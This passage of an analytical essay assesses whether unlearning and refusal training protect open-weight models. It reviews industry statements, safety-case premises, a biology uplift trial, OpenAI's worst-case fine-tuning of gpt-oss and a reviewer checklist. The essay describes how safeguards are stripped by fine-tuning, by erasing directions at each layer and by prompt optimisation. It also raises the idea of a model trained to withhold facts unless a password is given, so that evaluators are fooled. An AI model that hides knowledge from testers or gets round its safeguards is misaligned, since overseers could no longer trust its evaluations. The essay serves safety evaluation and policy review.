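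The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that many users will probably lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards. Skill matters less now that newcomers can download models with the safeguards already removed, but lack of incentive is still a reason to think that most people who download open models will never misuse them.

### What developers say

Google told the Financial Times that removing refusals in this way is "a known technical challenge facing all open models". It added that its open models go through rigorous safety evaluations before launch. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said that it assesses what its open models can do and holds back any version with a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. GitHub, which hosts the program, said that it bans direct support for attacks but allows code that someone could misuse,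 because such code has educational value and helps security researchers. (Alice had not contacted Google, Meta or GitHub before it shared its findings with the newspaper.)

Google's answer and the account of Meta's policy both rely on checking before release that the model isn't too dangerous. Neither includes a claim that refusals survive once the weights are public. The check therefore has to cover the model without its refusals, since that is the version an attacker will use.

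Thinking Machines writes in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that refusal "cannot be treated as a durable safeguard for an open-weight release". Before releasing the open models Inkling and Inkling-Small, the company fine-tuned versions that complied with harmful requests and tested them on chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber tasks. These versions provided no new help compared with open models that were already available. Four outside organisations also tested the models before release.

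This is a more honest basis for a release than a refusal rate, although the company ran the fine-tuning study itself. The standard is also relative, so a model that adds little to what people can already download may still be dangerous if the earlier models were. Whoever releases the most capable open model cannot use this argument. Thinking Machines acknowledges that its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier.

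### The companies' case for open weights

On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter to American policymakers, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Nvidia hosts. Nvidia and Microsoft led the group, according to Fortune (2026), and Meta, IBM, Mistral and Hugging Face were among the first to sign. By 3 August, Microsoft's copy listed more than 270 signatories, including Google and OpenAI but not Anthropic. It also listed EleutherAI, a research group that worked on the data filtering in *Deep Ignorance*.

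Much of the letter is about economics. Open models let universities, start-ups and public bodies build on advanced AI without training their own. They also put pressure on prices, and customers who run a model themselves don't depend on a single supplier.

The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argue against a ban for three reasons. Attackers in cybersecurity already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability. Closed models can fail or leak, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Open weights also let many outside researchers find weaknesses and build safeguards.

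The research on unlearning supports the last point. Łucki and colleagues needed the weights to show that RMU had left the knowledge in place, and a company that tested its own closed model might never have published such a result. But they used a model with seven billion parameters, so this benefit doesn't require releasing the most capable models.

The signatories make the point about defenders only for cybersecurity. It is strong for software, where whoever finds a flaw first can fix it, but harder to apply to biology, because a vaccine takes far longer to produce and distribute than a patch.

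Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and the main opponent in the industry, argues that open models become harder to control as they grow more capable, because nobody can revoke or update the weights after release. Nvidia replied that people can misuse any powerful technology and that these risks are not unique to open systems. That is true of misuse in general, but it doesn't answer Amodei's point that a released model can't be revoked, which the signatories had already conceded. The two sides mostly disagree about how much the benefits are worth, and neither claims that today's safeguards would survive in an open model.

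### Has anyone released a model with unlearning as a safeguard?

Developers of leading open models apparently don't use tamper-resistant training, although the best evidence covers only 2025. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the documentation of ten leading open models from that year. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, which the paper takes to include unlearning. Six mentioned curating the training data.

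O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the developers who report filtering described the method, the amount of data removed or the effect on the model. OpenAI's gpt-oss is the best-known of these developers' models, and Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's own worst-case test of it as evidence that the filtering was ineffective. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that a model without dangerous knowledge may be too naive to notice when someone is using it for harm.

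A developer could also have used unlearning without mentioning it. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), whether a model's documentation covers safety depends mainly on the developer, and the model's popularity barely predicts how thorough the documentation is. But outsiders can't test or rely on a safeguard they don't know about, so undisclosed unlearning would do little to increase their confidence in the model.

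There is less evidence for 2026, but it supports the same conclusion. Thinking Machines describes reducing a model's dangerous knowledge, whether by curating data or by intervening after training, as an open research question. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists better tamper-resistant unlearning as something researchers need to develop. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) had mentioned that companies as well as researchers were exploring unlearning, and called the available protections for open models immature.

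Developers have an obvious reason to hold back, since Casper and colleagues report that the best tamper resistance confirmed by outside testers withstands only several hundred steps of fine-tuning.

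## What a safety argument for an open model can take from unlearning

Developers who release a model's weights cannot take them back, so they have to make the case for the release in advance. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each premise, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If a developer relied on unlearning to prevent misuse in biology, the safety case would need these premises:

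- The released model lacks the hazardous knowledge.
- Someone with the weights cannot cheaply restore it.
- Nobody can easily supply it to the model from elsewhere.
- The benchmark that measures the knowledge tracks real danger.

Together, these claims would support the conclusion that the release gives an attacker little help. If any of them is false, the argument fails, although the release might still be safe for another reason, such as the model being too weak to help anyone.

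### Whether the knowledge is gone

Suppose a developer wanted to release the RMU version of Zephyr-7B because of its score on the WMDP biology questions. Corrected for lucky guesses, a score in percent gives the share of answers a model knows:

share known = (score − 25) / 75

The original model scored 64.4%, so by this formula it knew 53% of the answers. The RMU model scored 29.9% at release, which corresponds to knowing 7%. A reviewer who saw only these two numbers might well accept that the RMU model lacks the knowledge.

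After Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned the RMU model on ten harmless texts, it scored 61.6%, which is equivalent to knowing 49% of the answers and guessing the rest. Nearly all of that knowledge must therefore have been in the weights on the day of release, so the premise is false as written. It would be true to say that the unaltered model answers these questions only slightly better than by guessing, but that claim describes the model's outputs and is useful only where users cannot alter the model.

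No method has yet been shown to make the original premise true for a model that has already learned the hazardous material. Fabien Roger, who helped design the test that retrains a model on some forgotten facts and examines it on others, thinks a better method might. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM* suggests training a model on documents full of false facts about the dangerous subject, so that it cannot separate the true facts from the false ones. Roger adds that the simplest version failed in his experiments, that the false facts could mislead honest users, and that people could compile lists of them. He also suggests working out how training stores a fact and reversing the process, which nobody knows how to do, and filtering the training data, which has to happen before the model is trained.

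### Whether restoring it is expensive

Undoing RMU costs less than a cent of computing, and the methods designed to resist fine-tuning have mostly raised the cost to an amount an individual can still afford. Rosati and colleagues write that there is "no known method to definitively prevent training open weights".

A developer could make a weaker but testable claim about cost, for instance that no attack on a specified list restored the knowledge for less than $10,000. But the first person to succeed can publish the altered model for others to use, as people have done with refusal-trained models, so a safety case can't rely on estimates of a typical attacker's budget and skill.

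### Whether it can come from elsewhere

Models can use hazardous facts that a user puts in the prompt or that a search tool finds, so removing knowledge from the weights protects very little if that knowledge is easy to look up. A model that had only memorised such knowledge was not adding much danger in the first place. Unlearning would be most valuable for knowledge that is hard to find or assemble, but public benchmarks are least informative about that kind of knowledge because they omit questions that specialists consider sensitive.

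The model might also need no outside information. Barez and colleagues argue that a model can rebuild a harmful ability from harmless parts, for example by combining basic programming concepts into a way of breaking into a computer. They distinguish knowledge, such as a particular fact, from capabilities, which arise when many pieces of knowledge interact and may not be traceable to any specific training text. A developer can list facts for the model to forget, but would find it much harder to list every combination of harmless facts that would serve the same purpose.

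They support this more with reasoning than with experiments, and one result counts against a simple version of it. O'Brien and colleagues' strongly filtered model knew general biology but did no better than guessing on the harder form of the WMDP exam, so it had not rebuilt the missing facts. However, the model had 6.9 billion weights and answered without time to reason. Roger expects that some information is very hard to rediscover from scratch, but that models could work out other information given enough thinking time. So the premise may weaken as models get better at reasoning, even if the unlearning does not change.

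### Whether the benchmark tracks danger

A model's exam score does not directly measure how much it would help a person do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this gap with a randomized trial. The trial recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, who worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. One group had only the internet, while the other also had the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety classifiers.

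The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). This result suggests that the models did not help, but the trial could easily have missed an effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% and 18.8%, and with so few successes they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

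Other results point to a modest benefit. In growing human cells, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the group with models than in the other group. An analysis of all the tasks together, which the researchers designed after seeing how few people finished, estimates that models make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so it is possible that models give no benefit, and a tripling is unlikely.

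These models outperform experts on several biology benchmarks, yet they made little difference to beginners in the lab. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because video is better than text at showing how to handle cells. For the group with models, the hardest part was often getting correct answers, since the models frequently gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for one of the tasks.

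This weakens the benchmark premise. A high WMDP score may overstate how much a model helps, and a 35-point fall may barely change an attacker's chances. The trial measured neither effect, because it did not use WMDP or an unlearned model. A direct test would give one group the original model and another the unlearned one. By the standard sample-size formula, detecting a fall in the success rate from 6% to 3% would take roughly 750 people per group (for 80% power at the 5% significance level). Nobody is likely to run eight weeks of laboratory work on that scale, so reviewers will have to rely on indirect evidence.

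The trial does not prove that releases are safe, either. Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate worst-case risk. The participants had four hours of training in using the models and no specialised biology software, the models date from mid-2025, and a real attacker might not be a beginner. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, where a model might help more or less than it did at the bench.

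### How the verdict depends on access

A company that offers only a chat service can rely on the weaker premise about outputs, because prompts that anyone could write recovered little from RMU models. The safety case then depends on keeping the weights secret, so it must also cover theft, since a thief would get everything that an open release provides.

After Arditi and Chughtai showed how shallow RMU was, a WMDP co-author replied that the WMDP paper had focused on customers who fine-tune the original model through a company's service. In that setting, the company can apply unlearning after each customer finishes fine-tuning.

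The reply is good because ordinary fine-tuning can't undo unlearning that comes after it. The ETH tests do not show whether a customer could prepare a copy so that the company's unlearning works badly on it, for example by teaching the model to express the knowledge in a form that the forget set does not cover. The company would also have to repeat the unlearning and its tests for every customer's copy.

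This arrangement also hurts honest customers. After RMU, Zephyr did hardly better than guessing on virology, which would make it useless to someone developing a vaccine. Li and colleagues propose giving approved users the original model under strict guidelines, after identity checks like those banks carry out. This also answers Barez and colleagues' concern that the same details about a software flaw can be essential to a defender and dangerous in an attacker's hands. The proposal works only if the company controls who uses which version.

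Once a model's weights are released, attackers can modify their copies, and the developer can't change those copies in response. Nobody checks who downloads the weights, so someone defending a vaccine laboratory gets the same file as an attacker. The weaker premise about the model's outputs also no longer helps the safety argument.

### One layer among several

Łucki and colleagues question whether unlearning has any practical advantage over refusal training, because the same kinds of intervention defeated both in their tests. Their argument is strong for an open model, where the attacker can use all of these interventions. It is weaker for a chat service, where the attacker can only send prompts and RMU holds up better than refusal training usually does.

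Roger similarly considers existing methods "much closer to refusal training than to information removal". Unlike the ETH group, he uses this as a reason to work on removal. If removal succeeded, jailbreaks could not recover the removed knowledge, and developers could also withhold knowledge from AI systems they do not fully trust.

People who defend current unlearning methods usually present them as one safeguard among many. According to the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), developers increasingly combine safeguards in training, deployment and post-deployment monitoring, so that the failure of one does less harm. They have good reason to do this, because the update reports that sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

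Combining layers of protection multiplies their effect only if they fail independently. Suppose refusal training stops 90% of attackers and unlearning also stops 90%. If the failures are independent, 1% of attackers get past both. If the same short fine-tuning run defeats both, 10% get past, and the second layer adds nothing. A company running its own model can add other kinds of layers, such as filters on prompts and answers, usage monitoring and the ability to close accounts. A released model loses all of these unless the person running it chooses to keep them. The remaining protections are all in the weights, so one attacker can work on them all at once.

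Barez and colleagues also call unlearning "one component in a broader safety framework", but they warn that it can interfere with the other components. A model that no longer understands security flaws may fail to notice them in code it writes for an honest user. If developers keep finding knowledge to remove, each round of unlearning starts from a model that the previous round damaged. Barez and colleagues suggest looking for other ways to control what models can do. In an open model, unlearning has these drawbacks without much of the benefit that would justify them in a chat service.

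### Testing the model without its safeguards

A developer can avoid having to argue that its safeguards will hold by assuming that they will all fail. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, did this at OpenAI before the company released its open model gpt-oss. They object that developers usually report how often a new open model refuses dangerous requests, which measures the released version but not what it could do after an attacker modifies it.

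They imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Acting as that attacker, they first trained gpt-oss to comply with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general ability. They then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology, where the model could use a web browser, and in cybersecurity, where it practiced on hacking exercises.

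They compared the results with other open models and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level. A model rated High in biology can give beginners meaningful help in creating known threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of four biology tests and lower on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly three to five points better than the open model DeepSeek R1 with browsing. It fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

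The training hardly helped with cybersecurity tasks. The model had never refused them, and most of its failures came from poor planning and clumsy tool use. Neither it nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the risk from models people could already use, and this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

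This argument needs no claim that anything is missing from the weights or hard to restore. Much of the gain in biology came from the browser and from removing refusals, so the test also covers knowledge from outside, at least in part. It still needs benchmarks that track danger, though the tests were closer to real work than a multiple-choice exam. (The researchers used WMDP's biology and chemistry questions as training material, so WMDP could no longer serve as a fair test of the resulting model.)

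Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were small and their tools simple, so a determined attacker might do better. They also acknowledge that they did not fine-tune the rival open models in the same way, so they underestimated those models and probably overstated what gpt-oss added.

OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the original training data and roughly halved some biological datasets. The researchers did not train the missing documents back in, though they acknowledge that this might have raised the scores. Their worst-case test therefore left one safeguard in place. They found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model trained without that reduction, and suggest that an attacker might gain little in the short term from adding more biology data. Casper and colleagues took the test as evidence that the filter had not worked. A comparison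 between two different models cannot settle which reading is right.

Like the one Thinking Machines used, this standard is relative, so small increases can add up. If each of five releases scores three points above the best open model before it, the last scores 15 points above the starting level. Wallace and colleagues raise this danger and say that developers should consider absolute risk too. The reference point moves quickly. The 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* puts open models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

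Unlearning could earn a place in an argument of this kind. A developer would attack the original and the unlearned model equally hard and compare the results:

credit for unlearning = worst-case score of the original − worst-case score of the unlearned model

The RMU version of Zephyr gets about zero credit on the biology exam, because erasing a direction at every layer restored its full score. TAR would get about 35 points of credit, based on the attacks that Che and colleagues ran. But the TAR model could barely write, so the developer would have to show that the credit did not come from general damage to the model.

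### What a reviewer should ask for

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives reviewers reasons to test for tampering but no standard to apply. More than 100 experts wrote it, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, it finds that technical safeguards have significant limitations and that misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, as Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes, so a developer cannot claim to have met its requirements.

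A reviewer can set requirements from the experiments instead. The list below starts with the cheaper checks, since one clear failure is enough to reject a claim of removal:

- The developer states exactly what it claims: whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden, from whom, and after which attacks. Qi and colleagues showed how easily a broad claim of durability outruns the tests behind it.
- The exam includes a version without answer options, and the developer reports written answers and scores on neighbouring subjects alongside the average for general ability. A model that can no longer write or has lost virology altogether has not passed.
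- Someone other than the developer tries to recover the knowledge without teaching the model anything, by erasing directions at each layer, deleting weights and optimizing prompts. They should know how the unlearning works and adapt their attacks to it.
- The same people fine-tune the model on small amounts of unrelated text, with a wide range of learning rates and several orders of the data. They report the best recovery, not the average.
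- Every fine-tuning test has two controls: the original model and a model that never saw the hazardous material, both given the same training. Without them, the objection of Feng and colleagues applies: the test may have put the answers in.
- The developer unlearns a set of independent facts, and the testers retrain the model on some and examine it on the rest. The facts should come from the model's original training and not be inventions added later.
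- The testers prove that their method can find hidden knowledge in this particular model, using facts that are certainly still in the weights, as Deeb and Roger did with invented birthdays. The discussion under Roger's post explains why this matters. If a model strongly resisted fine-tuning, its developer could make it withhold facts unless the prompt contained a password, and the retraining test would wrongly report that the facts were gone.
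- Specialists grade the recovered model's explanations for accuracy, with the original model's answers mixed in so that they do not know which is which.
- The testers give the unlearned model a search tool and relevant papers and measure how much of the original model's usefulness returns.
- The developer fine-tunes both the original and the unlearned model to be as harmful as possible and reports the difference, together with how each compares with the open models and search tools that people already have.
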